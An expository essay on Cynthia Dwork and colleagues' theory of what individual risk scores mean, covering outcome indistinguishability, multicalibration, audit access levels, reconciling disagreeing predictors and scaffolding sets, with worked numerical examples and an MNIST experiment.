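# Cynthia Dwork on the meaning of individual probabilities and risk scores

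## What a probability for one person could mean

An individual probability is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for one person's chance of something that happens at most once, such as surviving five years after a cancer diagnosis or paying back a particular loan. Software produces these numbers in bulk, usually as risk scores, and doctors, lenders and courts act on them. Cynthia Dwork is a computer scientist at Harvard, best known for differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee of privacy for people whose data go into published statistics. Since 2020 she and various co-authors have been working out what a risk score can mean. Their answer, which borrows an idea from cryptography, is that scores are acceptable if no efficient test can distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random according to the scores.

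We can test whether a die lands on six one time in six by throwing it a few thousand times, but we cannot test a patient's five-year risk this way, because the patient lives through those five years only once. Dwork told a Harvard audience, in a lecture reported by The Harvard Crimson, that if she predicts something with probability three quarters, it may or may not happen, and neither outcome shows whether the three quarters was right. In her abstract for another lecture, the Simons Foundation's *Fairness, Randomness, and the Crystal Ball*, she asks what the probability of a non-repeatable event is and adds that, without a satisfactory answer, "we cannot even specify the goal of an ideal algorithm". This is a problem for engineers as much as for philosophers. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that a programmer who sorts a list of numbers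 knows what a correct result looks like, whereas prediction has no such agreed standard.

### Counting people of the same type

The most natural reading of a person's score is as a frequency. People who share a few recorded facts form a type, and the score is the fraction of people of that type who had the outcome. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona, 2020) considers this reading first. If the data on a patient are her age and the shape of her tumor's boundary, there are few types with many patients in each, and the score has a plain meaning. But predictors now use genomes, browsing histories and social media connections. Just thirty-three yes/no facts make 8.6 billion possible types, more than there are people alive. When each person is the only one of her type, the frequency for that type is either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which until her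 outcome is observed.

One could use fewer facts, but then one has to choose which ones. Philip Dawid, a Cambridge statistician, worked through this question in *On Individual Risk* (2014), a survey that Dwork and her co-authors call "inspiring" and cite as their philosophical starting point. His example is the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next twelve months. An insurer might match Sam to past customers on age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, and look up how many of them died. A different choice of variables gives a different number, and any short list leaves out things the insurer knows about Sam. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.

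As more facts are added, the frequency might settle at a value that Dawid calls the "deep" risk. He sees no clear reason why the frequency should settle and little evidence that it does. The evidence would also be hard to gather, because each added fact shrinks the matching group, until only Sam is left. Even for a coin toss, enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the table might make the probability 0 or 1.

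Dawid's best-known case is Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. The figure seems to come from a genetic testing company, which gave it as the upper end of the risk by age 70 among people with a mutation in either of two genes, so it describes a group. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that Jolie was right to take it as her own risk, as long as the risk is understood to depend on a model and to be constructed rather than discovered. That position is coherent, but many models could each supply a number for her, and it doesn't establish which one to use. The choice matters more when the score is a 0.7 "chance" that a child is in danger at home, an example from Dwork's abstract for the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Prediction, fairness, and... complexity theory?*

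### A chance that Nature fixes

In the other reading, a person's probability is a fact about the world. Suppose that Nature, the papers' name for the process that produces real individuals and their outcomes, assigns each person a true probability, p*, and that the person's outcome is a single toss of a coin with that bias. Every individual probability is then well defined, but it can't be determined from the person's outcome because each coin is tossed only once.

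Two different worlds could produce records that look alike. In one, p* is 0.5 for everybody. In the other, a fair coin toss settled each person's outcome long ago, so p* is 1 for about half of the people and 0 for the rest, with no pattern. In both worlds, about half the people have the outcome and nothing in the data predicts who. Dwork described a pair of this kind in the Harvard lecture, one world with no uncertainty about the future and one with real uncertainty, and said that the two "are really indistinguishable".

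Standard measures of error do not distinguish the two worlds either. Gopalan and Hu consider squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. It is the sum of how far the predictions lie from p* and how much the outcomes scatter around p*, and an observer sees only the sum. Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a squared error of 0.25 in either world. With live coin tosses, the predictions are perfect and the 0.25 is all scatter, whereas with prewritten results there is no scatter and the 0.25 is all error in the predictions.

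Dwork and colleagues conclude that positing p* does not explain what a score means, and they design their definitions not to depend on whether p* ever takes values other than 0 and 1. Dawid writes more bluntly that nobody should judge his forecasts by how well they estimate the "objective" individual risks, partly because nobody knows those risks and partly because "there are no such things!"

Dawid's own proposal instead starts with a forecaster's individual probabilities, wherever they came from, and compares them with what happens. The basic requirement is calibration, which means that it should rain on 30% of the days for which the forecaster says 30%. This is too easy to meet. Where it rains every second day, a forecaster who says 50% every evening is calibrated but can't tell wet days from dry ones. So Dawid also requires the average forecast to match the proportion of rainy days on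 subsets of days chosen in advance, such as the odd-numbered ones, and then on every subset that somebody could pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days.

At that strength, the requirement nearly determines the individual probabilities. Two forecasters who use the same information and both satisfy it must come to agree in the long run. This is striking because the requirement concerns only group frequencies. But the result has large drawbacks, which Dawid lists himself. The agreement holds only in the limit, so one could change the forecasts for any finite number of individuals without violating the requirement. No system that forecasts from past data is guaranteed to satisfy the requirement whatever weather follows. The risks also depend on the information used, so a forecaster with better instruments will have different, equally valid ones.

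### Outcomes that no efficient test can tell apart

Dwork and colleagues keep the principle that outcomes should be the judge, and they limit the judge's computing power. A predictor is a function p that gives each individual i a number p(i) between 0 and 1. Draw an individual at random from the population. Write o* for that individual's real outcome, 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and write õ for a modeled outcome, which comes from tossing a coin that lands on 1 with probability p(i). A distinguisher A is a test that takes an individual together with an outcome and answers 0 or 1. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability, for a chosen class of distinguishers and a small tolerance ε, if every A in the class meets this condition:

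|Pr(A(i, o*) = 1) − Pr(A(i, õ) = 1)| ≤ ε

The people are the same on both sides and only the outcomes differ. In the full definition, A may also have access to the prediction p(i), or to more of the predictor. An answer of 1 does not count as a pass, unlike in the older literature on forecasting, where a forecaster wants to pass the tests as often as possible. A predictor fails if A answers 1 too often or too rarely on its modeled outcomes.

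In the paper's example, Nature is deterministic, with p* equal to 1 for half of the people and 0 for the other half. If the halves are easy to recognize, a predictor can learn them and come close to p*. But if no efficient procedure, given a person's data, can guess which half she belongs to noticeably better than a coin toss, then a score of 1/2 for everyone satisfies outcome indistinguishability for all efficient tests.

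To see why, let A be any test and, for each person i, let D(i) = A(i, 1) − A(i, 0), which is nonzero exactly when the outcome changes the test's answer for that person. A's average answers on real and modeled outcomes differ by a quarter of the difference between D's average in one half and its average in the other. Computing D takes only two runs of A, so an efficient test with a sizable gap between those answers would give an efficient way of telling the halves apart, and by assumption none exists.

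So 1/2 is the best model for the available data, even though nobody's true probability is 1/2, and new data can overturn it. Suppose a laboratory finds a blood marker that everyone in the first half carries and nobody in the second half does. The test "has the marker and the outcome occurred" returns 1 with probability 0.5 on real outcomes and 0.25 on modeled ones, so the score of 1/2 fails. Dwork and colleagues expect this to happen in practice. They propose adding the new measurement to the data, strengthening the tests accordingly, and continuing to correct the old predictor instead of starting over. Dawid's point that risk is relative to information still holds here, but risk is also relative to computing power.

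A score that no test can refute can still differ from the real probability. In the example of Nature's halves, a score of 1/2 is irrefutable but wrong by 1/2 for every person. *Defensive Generation* (2026) therefore seems to go too far when it says, as motivation, that if no computational process can tell a model's data from Nature's, the model "effectively is" the real process that generates the data. *Beyond Bernoulli* (2022), by Dwork, Kim and colleagues, is more careful. It describes such a predictor as a model for "individual probabilities" that efficient tests cannot refute, and it keeps the term in quotation marks.

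### Accuracy within groups

The definition, which covers every test in a class, is almost the same as a requirement that fairness researchers had already studied. An example with 200 people shows why.

A predictor gives each of 200 people a score of 0.5, and 100 of them have the outcome. These scores are calibrated, which means that among the people with a given score v, a fraction v has the outcome. The 200 people fall into two groups of 100. In group A, 70 people have the outcome, and in group B, 30 do. The score is too low by 0.20 in A and too high by 0.20 in B, and the errors cancel in the total.

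Multiaccuracy rules this out by requiring the average prediction to match the average outcome, up to a tolerance, in every group of a chosen collection. If the collection includes A and B, a score of 0.5 for everyone does not meet this requirement.

It also fails indistinguishability. With real outcomes, the test "in A and the outcome occurred" is true of 70 people in 200, a probability of 0.35. With modeled outcomes, a random person is in A with probability 0.5 and then has the outcome with probability 0.5, so the probability is 0.25. Dividing the gap of 0.10 by A's share of the population, 0.5, gives 0.20, which is the error of the scores in A. Dwork and colleagues prove that for any group, the error in the average score equals the gap on the matching test divided by the group's share of the population.

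Tests can also be translated into groups. Any deterministic test defines two groups, the people for whom it outputs 1 when the outcome is 1 and the people for whom it outputs 1 when the outcome is 0. Its gap can be no larger than the sum of the scores' errors in those two groups. Consider a test that outputs 1 for members of A who have the outcome and for members of B who do not. It outputs 1 at a rate of 0.70 on real outcomes (140 people in 200) and 0.50 on modeled ones. The gap of 0.20 is the sum of the errors in A and B, each 0.20 and weighted by one half. If everyone in A has a score of 0.7 and everyone in B has a score of 0.3, both errors and the gap disappear. A list of groups and a list of tests can thus express the same requirement, and checking whether a person belongs to a group takes about as much computation as running the corresponding test.

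A predictor can be accurate on average in a group and still treat its members arbitrarily. Someone could pick 70 members of A at random, score them 1, and score the other 30 at 0. The average score in A is then 0.7, which matches the true rate, but only about 49 of the 70 people scored 1 will have the outcome. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, addresses this by requiring calibration within every group of the collection, and the groups may overlap. The corresponding tests must use the score. The test "in A, scored 1, and the outcome occurred" outputs 1 with probability of about 0.245 on real outcomes and 0.35 on modeled ones. Dividing the difference of 0.105 by 0.35, the fraction of the population who are in A with a score of 1, gives 0.30, which is the distance between the score of 1 and the true rate of 0.7. Dwork and colleagues show that multicalibration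 and indistinguishability to tests that use the score each imply the other, with some loss in the tolerances and with scores rounded to a fixed grid.

The equivalence gives the scores a checkable meaning. A score of 0.7 for a member of A means that, in every listed group she belongs to, about 70% of the people with her score have the outcome. But 0.7 is not the only defensible score for her. Giving everyone 0.5 was also calibrated over all 200 people. Gopalan and Hu similarly point out that one calibrated forecaster can give a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and another 30%, without contradiction, because they average over different sets of days. Sam's insurer faces the same situation. Multicalibration adds the requirement that a single set of scores be calibrated for many reference classes at once.

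Errors in very small groups are still hard to detect, because the gap equals the group's error multiplied by its share of the population. An error of 0.20 in a group that makes up 1% of the population produces a gap of only 0.002, so protecting smaller groups requires a smaller tolerance ε. For one person among the 200, a score that is wrong by 0.5 shifts the answer rate of any such test by at most 0.0025.

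## What a test may see and what is predicted

Whether a test can refute a set of scores depends on how much of the predictor the test may see. It also depends on the kind of outcome being predicted, because the length of a hospital stay has many possible values, while survival has only two.

### Four levels of access

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives patients' files, each with an outcome. The outcomes are either the real ones or random draws based on the program's estimates, and the board should not be able to tell which.

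With no access, the board sees only the files and the outcomes. Sample access adds the program's score for each patient in the files. With oracle access, the board can also run the program on any other patient, such as a similar one ten years older. With code access, the board can read the program. No access corresponds to multiaccuracy, and sample access corresponds to multicalibration.

Oracle access is more powerful than sample access only if the board can make follow-up queries about a patient after seeing the file. Suppose the board may query the program for as long as it likes beforehand, but must condense what it learns into a short note before opening the file. Dwork and colleagues prove that these earlier queries add nothing to sample access, because one could prepare a separate test for every possible note.

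### Correcting a predictor until no test succeeds

At every level of access, some predictor satisfies the requirement, and its size has a limit that does not depend on how complicated Nature is. The proof gives a procedure for building one. The procedure starts with a score of 1/2 for everybody and looks for a test that succeeds, meaning one with a gap of more than ε. It uses that test to correct the scores, then looks again, and stops when no test succeeds.

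Let Δ be the test's rate of answering 1 on real outcomes minus its rate on modeled ones, and let D(i) be A(i, 1) − A(i, 0), as before. The correction is

new p(i) = p(i) + (Δ/2) · D(i),

with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearer limit.

In the earlier example of 200 people, everyone has a score of 0.5 and the true rate in group A is 0.7. The test "in A and the outcome occurred" has a gap of 0.10, so everyone in A moves up by 0.05, to 0.55. The gap is now 0.075, and the next correction brings A to 0.5875. If ε is 0.05, a third correction is enough, because it leaves A at about 0.616 and the gap at 0.042. Corrections from the matching test for group B lower its scores in the same way.

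To show that the procedure always ends, Dwork and colleagues track the average squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities p*. Δ equals the average of (p*(i) − p(i)) · D(i), so a successful test always identifies a direction in which the scores are wrong. Moving the scores by (Δ/2) · D(i) lowers the squared distance by at least Δ² and adds back at most Δ²/4, so each correction reduces it by at least 3ε²/4. Scores of 1/2 start with a squared distance of at most 1/4, and it can't fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 133 when ε is 0.05. Running the procedure doesn't require knowing p*, which appears only in the proof.

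The number of past cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so a million tests take roughly twice as many cases as a thousand. The computation is more demanding, because the simple version of the procedure runs every test in every round, and no efficient shortcut is known for rich collections of tests.

The finished predictor also has to contain every test used to correct it. With no access or sample access, its size is at most on the order of s/ε², where s is the number of logic gates in the largest test. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) proves that, even with no access, the predictor in the worst case has to be more complex than the tests by a factor that grows as 1/ε².

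Oracle access can require a far larger predictor. A test that makes q queries must contain q copies of the current predictor, and each correction runs the test twice, so the predictor grows by a factor of about 2q per round. With ten queries and a hundred rounds, it could have more gates than there are atoms in the visible universe. The bound for code access is even larger, doubly exponential in 1/ε² if the tests may grow with the program they read.

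### What queries can reveal

These are upper limits, and a better procedure might need much less. Dwork and colleagues show that if counting cliques is as hard as most researchers believe, no procedure can avoid the problem in general for oracle access.

A clique is a set of people in a network who all know one another. The known methods for counting cliques of k people among n take time that grows as n to a power proportional to k. The assumption is that no method is fundamentally faster. This is unproved, but a much faster method would refute a counting version of the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

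The proof uses an artificial Nature in which the "individuals" are networks, each paired with a clique size, and the yes/no outcome encodes how many cliques of that size the network has. Counts for one size make it easy to compute counts for the next. In a network of acquaintances, for example, one can count triangles, or cliques of three, by counting the pairs of each person's acquaintances who know each other and dividing the total by three, since each triangle is counted once for each member. Among four people who all know one another, each person has three such pairs, which gives a total of 12 and therefore four triangles.

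The first test checks outcomes for the smallest cliques by itself. A predictor that satisfies it must be right about nearly all of them, so the next test can query the predictor for those counts and use them to check cliques one size larger, and so on. (An extra step corrects the predictor's occasional mistakes.) Each test takes about n³ time, however large the cliques. But a predictor that satisfies all the tests has to count the largest cliques without help, which takes enormously longer when k is large. Any faster predictor fails some test by more than 1/(100k). With sample access, where tests see files and scores but cannot query the predictor, a fairly small predictor satisfies all tests of the same size, even for this Nature, so equally fast tests can refute it only if they can query it.

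Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the risk tools they examine, including those that courts use in the United States. This seems sensible, since nobody knows in advance whether past records will be enough to audit a particular tool. But the theorem proves only that hard cases exist. It does not show that survival or reoffending has anything like the structure of clique counting, or that any tool in use has a fault that only queries would reveal. Failing a query audit also would not prove that the developer could have done better, since in the clique example every computationally feasible predictor fails.

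### Outcomes with more than two values

If a patient's chance of surviving is 0.7, her chance of dying is 0.3, so one number fixes the whole distribution, which is called a Bernoulli distribution. An expected hospital stay of 6 days does not fix the distribution, because the patient could be certain to stay 6 days or equally likely to stay 2 or 10. Anyone drawing modeled outcomes therefore has to choose a distribution. In *Beyond Bernoulli*, Dwork and colleagues define several versions of outcome indistinguishability that handle this choice differently.

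In the generative version, the predictor gives each person a complete distribution over outcomes. Modeled outcomes are drawn from that distribution, and the tests may inspect all of it. This version is the most demanding. It can always be satisfied, because Nature's own distributions satisfy it, but learning a full distribution for every person can take a great deal of computing.

The parametric version saves effort by fixing the shape of the distribution in advance. The predictor might give only a mean and a variance, and the modeled stay is then drawn from the Gaussian distribution (bell curve) with those values. If the shape is wrong, no choice of mean and variance will fix it. Hospitals record stays in whole days, but a Gaussian draw is almost never a whole number, so a test that checks for whole numbers can tell real stays from those of any Gaussian model. Rounding would fix that flaw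 but would not produce the few patients who stay for months. Yes/no scores don't have this problem because every distribution over two outcomes is Bernoulli.

The existential version makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. The predictor gives chosen statistics for each person, such as the mean, and is acceptable if at least one generative model has exactly those statistics for everyone and no test can distinguish that model from Nature. The same model has to pass every test. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, rescaled here to days, nobody stays more than 10 days and half of the patients stay at most 5, but the predictor gives everyone a mean of 10. A model in which everyone stays exactly 10 days passes a test that checks whether stays are at most 10 days, and a model in which half stay 0 days and half stay 20 passes a test that checks whether they are at most 5. No model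 with a mean of 10 passes both tests, because the stays would then average at most 7.5 days. The guarantee is limited in practice because it establishes that a suitable model exists without supplying one.

The oblivious version restricts the tests instead. For a given person and prediction, a test's rate of answering 1 may depend on the outcome distribution only through the statistic being predicted. If stays can last up to 20 days, one such test answers 1 with probability equal to the stay divided by 20, so its overall rate is the mean stay divided by 20. All models with the same means give the same rate, so any of them can supply the outcomes. This test would detect the false mean of 10 directly, since it answers 1 half of the time on modeled stays and at most 37.5% of the time on real ones. But a correct mean of 6 passes every oblivious test whether the patients all stay 6 days or split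 evenly between 2 and 10. That difference matters to a hospital planning its beds for day 8, because only in the second case would any of the patients still be there.

The test-and-correct procedure also works for the generative version, but adding a fixed amount to some probabilities could make others negative. Dwork and colleagues therefore multiply the probabilities instead, using a technique called multiplicative weights. Every patient starts with the same distribution, such as equal chances for each stay from 1 to 20 days. When a test succeeds, the procedure finds the outcomes for which the test outputs 1 for a given patient. It multiplies the probabilities of those outcomes by e^(ε/2) if the model produces them too rarely and by e^(−ε/2) if it produces them too often, then rescales the distribution to sum to 1.

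Suppose that ε is 0.1 and that 30% of patients actually stay longer than 10 days, while the model predicts 50%. One correction lowers the model's figure only to 48.8%, but the number of corrections is limited. Progress is now measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far one distribution is from another. Each correction reduces its average over patients by at least ε²/4. If the model starts by giving N possible outcomes equal probability, the divergence is initially at most ln N, so there can be at most 4 ln N/ε² corrections. That is about 1,200 for 20 possible lengths of stay and only twice as many for 400. The computing time grows much faster, roughly in proportion to N, because a correction may have to run the test on every possible outcome.

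### Checking a predicted variance

Often a mean and some measure of spread would be enough, without a full distribution. The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, but it is awkward to check.

In a group where half of the patients are certain to stay 2 days and the other half 10, each patient's own variance is 0. The group's mean stay is 6 days and every stay is 4 days from the mean, so the group's variance is 16. A perfect predictor gives every patient a variance of 0, but the stays of the patients given 0 have a variance of 16. If calibration required people with a predicted variance of v to have outcomes with variance v, a perfect predictor would not be calibrated.

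Means do not cause this problem, because a group's mean is the average of its members' means. A group's variance is the average of its members' variances plus the variance of their means. The second term is zero among people who share a mean, but in the hospital example it accounts for the entire 16. *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) therefore sorts people by predicted mean as well as predicted variance. In every listed group, the people who share both predictions must have outcomes with that mean and that variance. The patients predicted to stay 2 days and those predicted to stay 10 now form separate sets, each with a variance of 0, so the perfect predictor is acceptable again. The same approach works for higher central moments, which are averages of higher powers of the deviation from the mean.

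Learning such a predictor seems circular, because one can't compute squared distances from the predicted mean until the means are fixed, but the means have to be right within sets that depend on the predicted variances. Jung and colleagues alternate between correcting the means and correcting the variances, and prove that this process settles after a small number of rounds.

The result gives usable margins of error. If the predicted mean is 6 days and the predicted variance is 1, Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often an outcome can fall far from its mean, gives an interval from about 2.8 to 9.2 days that covers at least 90% of stays. This coverage holds, up to the tolerances, among the people with those predictions in every sufficiently large listed group. An ordinary interval that covers 90% of all patients could miss most of the stays in some small group. The predicted variances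 can also show where the data are poor, since a group whose outcomes are hard to predict from the recorded facts will tend to get higher variances.

A predicted variance, like a score of 1/2, can therefore reflect ignorance as much as chance. If nothing in the records distinguishes the 2-day patients from the 10-day patients, predicting a mean of 6 and a variance of 16 for everybody satisfies the requirement, although no patient's own variance is 16.

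*Beyond Bernoulli* reaches the same guarantee by predicting the mean of the squared stay instead of the variance. A group's mean squared stay is the average of its members' values. For the two halves of the hospital group it is 4 and 100, which average to 52. Subtracting 36, the square of the group's mean stay, gives the variance, 16. Dwork and colleagues prove that multicalibration and the oblivious version of indistinguishability each imply the other for any statistic that averages in this way.

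They also prove that sorting by the mean matters. If the tests don't see a predicted mean, a predictor can give everybody a variance of 0, and 0 for every higher central moment, and still satisfy the existential version in a large population. This is possible because a model can assign each patient, with certainty, one stay drawn from that patient's true distribution. Nobody in the model has any variance, but across many patients the stays have the same pattern as the real ones.

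## When an irrefutable score is also a true one

A predictor can pass every test in a class and still be far from p*, as in the earlier example of Nature's halves. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can therefore produce an "incorrect" model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect. An obvious remedy is to test the predictions as well as the outcomes.

### Testing the predictions themselves

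Suppose a test sees a person's real outcome, along with either the true probability p*(i) or the predicted one p(i). The new requirement, which Dwork and colleagues call prediction indistinguishability, is that the test answer 1 almost equally often in both cases. They show that one very simple test can make meeting this requirement as hard as finding p*.

The test returns 0 with probability equal to the distance between the number it is given and the outcome. If Nature is deterministic, p*(i) always equals the outcome, so the test always returns 1 when given p*. When given a prediction of 0.7 for someone who has the outcome, it returns 0 with probability 0.3, which is the predictor's error for that person. Across the population, the gap between how often the test returns 1 on p* and on the predictions is the predictor's average error, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows an average error of at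 most 0.01. The proof also covers a p* that is close to 0 or 1 for most people, with a slightly weaker bound. It doesn't cover every p*. For example, if p* is 0.5 for everybody, this test returns 1 half of the time whatever the predictions are.

Getting close to p* is usually impossible. If p* is a random list of zeros and ones, getting close requires seeing nearly everybody's outcome. If a short secret formula generates a p* that only looks random, the data may contain enough information, but no efficient program can extract it. Nobody could run the test anyway, since it requires p*(i) as an input.

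Some tests avoid this problem because they output 1 at about the same rate for any predictor, as long as the outcomes are drawn from that predictor's own probabilities. Tests from the older forecasting literature have this property, because a forecaster who knows p* almost always passes them. Such a test outputs 1 at about the same rate on real outcomes paired with p* as on modeled outcomes paired with p, so real outcomes paired with p can be compared with either. For these tests, prediction indistinguishability and outcome indistinguishability are equivalent, up to a factor of three in the tolerance.

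### Two predictors that disagree

Since passing the tests does not determine p*, two predictors can both pass and give the same person different scores. One lender's model might give an applicant a 0.7 chance of repaying while another's gives her 0.4, even though both models are calibrated in every listed group. Machine learning researchers call this predictive multiplicity. This is a serious objection to using the scores, because a lender who refuses her because of the 0.4 has no obvious reason to prefer that score to the 0.7.

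In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) reply that two parties who accept the same data cannot keep disagreeing in this way about many people. Their disagreement identifies a group on which at least one of their models must be wrong.

Suppose the lenders compare their models on 1,000 past applicants whom neither used for training, and the scores differ by more than 0.2 for 100 of them. The first model gives the higher score for 60 of the 100, averaging 0.7 against the second model's 0.4. If 27 of those 60 people repaid, their repayment rate was 45%, and the first model's scores were too high by 0.25 on average. Its owner subtracts 0.25 from its score for every applicant it scores more than 0.2 above the second model, and the lenders compare again.

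Each such correction lowers the model's average squared error by the group's share of the population times the square of the correction, here 0.06 × 0.25², or about 0.004. As in the test-and-correct procedure, the corrections must therefore eventually stop, which happens only when the models differ by more than a chosen ε on less than a chosen fraction α of people. Roth and colleagues prove that this takes at most 16/(αε²) corrections times the sum of the two starting errors. If each model starts with a squared error of 0.2 and both α and ε are 0.1, the limit is 6,400 corrections. Roth and colleagues argue that multiplicity persisted in earlier studies because those studies kept every model within a fixed class, such as decision trees of limited depth, whereas a corrected model can leave its class.

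The process needs on the order of 1/(α³ε²) fresh cases, however complex the models or the records are. Roth and colleagues call this "remarkably small", and it is small compared with the roughly 1/(αε²) cases needed to measure the rate in a single group, but the absolute numbers can still be large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, agreement to within 0.1 for 90% of people takes 100,000 cases, and agreement to within 0.01 for 99% of people, their example, takes ten billion. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, so real models may need far fewer.

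A third party may then offer another model. To handle this, Roth and colleagues propose "contestable" models, each with one reserved dataset. Anyone may challenge a model by naming a group, and the model changes if the group is large enough and its average score is wrong. Each successful challenge lowers the squared error, so only a limited number can succeed. As a result, the number of challenges one dataset can handle grows exponentially with the size of the dataset.

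Models that agree can still be wrong. Two models that give everybody 0.5 agree from the start, even if every outcome was determined in advance. The corrections move the models closer to p*, but they stop once the models agree, which may happen early.

The reply doesn't settle matters for an individual either. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, a man among the 1% of people on whom the reconciled models still differ, and concede that they can say nothing about his true probability. They suggest that, because such people are few, an institution can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever score favors them. That seems sensible for a loan, but it helps less with preventive surgery, where it isn't clear which score favors the patient.

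The 1% could also all belong to one small minority. Roth and colleagues do show that the two models' averages within a group can differ by at most α divided by the group's share of the population, plus ε. But if the group is 1% of the population and α is 0.01, this limit is above 1, and two average probabilities can never differ by more than 1 anyway.

### Groups that force the right answer

*Scaffolding Sets* (Burhanpurkar, Deng and colleagues, 2021), which Dwork co-wrote, aims to approximate p* itself. It looks for a small collection of groups such that any predictor calibrated within all of them must be close to p*.

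Suppose p* is 0.2 for half of the people and 0.8 for the rest, and every group on the list contains the two halves in equal proportion. Half of the people in each group then have the outcome, so a score of 0.5 for everybody is multicalibrated. But it is wrong by 0.3 for every person, which gives a mean squared error of 0.09. Adding groups doesn't help if they also mix the halves equally.

Adding the two level sets of p*, the people at 0.2 and the people at 0.8, rules out a score of 0.5 in the first set, because only 20% of the people there have the outcome. It rules out every other wrong score too. People in that set who share a score each have a true probability of 0.2, so about 20% of them have the outcome, and calibration requires their score to be 0.2. The same argument applies to every level set, so a predictor that is calibrated within all of them equals p*, apart from the tolerances.

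Finding the level sets of p* seems to require knowing p*, but the groups can be smaller than the level sets, as long as p* is nearly constant within each one. Nobody has to know its value there in advance, because the outcomes in the group reveal it. The task is therefore to sort people into groups with similar true probabilities without knowing those probabilities.

One could instead list every group that a circuit of a certain size can recognize and hope the list includes the level sets. Finding a miscalibrated group could then mean searching the whole list, so Burhanpurkar and colleagues want a short one.

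### Cutting up a learned representation

Their method relies on the folk wisdom that a neural network's early layers extract useful features and its last layers turn those features into a probability. They train a network on yes/no outcomes, discard its last layers, and use the r numbers that the remaining layers compute for each person as that person's representation.

The algorithm splits the data into two halves. It uses the first half to divide people into B equal parts by the first coordinate of their representation, then divides each part into B by the second coordinate, and so on through all r coordinates. This gives B^r cells, for example 81 when B is 3 and r is 4. The algorithm then uses the second half to compute the fraction of people in each cell who had the outcome, and gives everyone in the cell that fraction as their score. Since the cells don't overlap, these averages replace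 the test-and-correct procedure. They are nearly calibrated in every cell whenever the data are independent draws and each cell has enough of them, even if the representation is useless.

Accuracy requires more. Up to a constant factor, the mean squared distance between the scores and p* is at most

L² · (r/B²)^β + L² · e^β + c².

The first term comes from the width of the cells. Two people in the same cell can have representations about √r/B apart, and L and β describe how much p* can change over that distance. The second term comes from error in the representation, and e is the mean squared distance between the learned representation and an ideal one from which p* can be computed. The third term is the calibration error c. For cell averages, c² is roughly B^r/n, where n is the number of people in each half of the data.

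More cuts make the cells narrower but leave fewer people in each. With r = 4 and β = 1, doubling B divides the first term by 4 and multiplies the third by 16. If the representation is good enough, the error at the best choice of B shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. With 20 coordinates instead of 4, halving it would take about 2,000 times as much. No method can improve on these rates in the worst case, so the representation has to be short.

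The bound assumes that a smooth function computes p* from some ideal representation, that the learned representation is close to that ideal, and that each learned coordinate is spread over its range without heavy clumping, so that the cuts produce narrow cells.

For some kinds of p*, Burhanpurkar and colleagues prove that a good representation is easy to find. If p* depends only on one weighted sum of a person's d features, as in certain networks, ordinary linear regression on the yes/no outcomes recovers the weights up to a common factor. The squared error is of order d/n, provided the features have a symmetric distribution. When p* depends on several weighted sums, they fit a separate regression to each of many related tasks and extract the directions the regressions share. The tasks must differ sufficiently from one another for this to work.

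If these assumptions fail, the method should at least do little damage. If somebody replaces the last layers of an existing network with cell averages, the new scores are no further from p* than the old ones were, apart from error terms for cell width and sample size. This is because a network whose last layers are smooth gives nearly the same score to everybody in a narrow cell, and the best single score for a cell is its average. Burhanpurkar and colleagues call this result "no harm". It requires no assumptions about p*, and training can enforce the smoothness. But with too few or too many cells, the error terms can make the new scores worse.

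A network can supply cells that recover p* even when it could not have learned p* directly. Burhanpurkar and colleagues give two examples. In the first, they adapt a function by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir that a three-layer network of moderate width can compute, but that a two-layer network can't approximate well unless its width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Yet the first layer of a particular two-layer network of moderate width gives a representation from which cell averages recover p*. In the second, p* has the same early layers as the allowed networks but needs larger weights in the last layer than they may have. This example is a little artificial, since one could allow larger weights. Both examples show that suitable early layers exist, but not that ordinary training would find them, although in the second the regression method can supply a sufficient first layer.

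### A trial on handwritten digits

Measuring the distance to p* requires knowing p*, so Burhanpurkar and colleagues defined it themselves. They used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They set each image's true probability to its digit divided by 10, so an image of a 9 got the outcome 1 with probability 0.9. They trained the network on the images and these random outcomes, without the digit labels or the probabilities.

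To check whether the early layers had learned enough, they first froze everything except the last two layers and retrained them on the true probabilities. The error on the test images dropped substantially, so the useful information was already in the representation and the original last layers had used it poorly.

In the main experiment, they cut a representation with four coordinates into B⁴ cells and compared the cell averages with the network's own scores, averaging the results over ten trials. The cell averages were closer to p* for B from 2 to 6 (16 to 1,296 cells), but began to overfit with more cells. At B = 9, each of the 6,561 cells held about 7.6 training images on average. (All 50,000 images seem to have been used for both the cuts and the averages, without the split that the theory requires.) Adding 1 to 20 layers to the network made little difference.

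This is encouraging, but the setting is favorable because there are only ten true probabilities, and each belongs to a type of image that networks recognize easily. Probabilities of five-year survival may not have this structure.

Outside an experiment like this, nobody can check whether the method has worked. In the first of the two worlds described earlier, p* is 0.5 for everybody, and in the second it is 0 or 1 with no pattern. The algorithm receives the same kind of data in both and gives everybody a score near 0.5, which is right only in the first world. The smoothness assumption also holds in the first world. In the second, it requires a representation that keeps people whose outcome will be 0 a definite distance from those whose outcome will be 1, and no efficient program can compute one if the two groups are indistinguishable.

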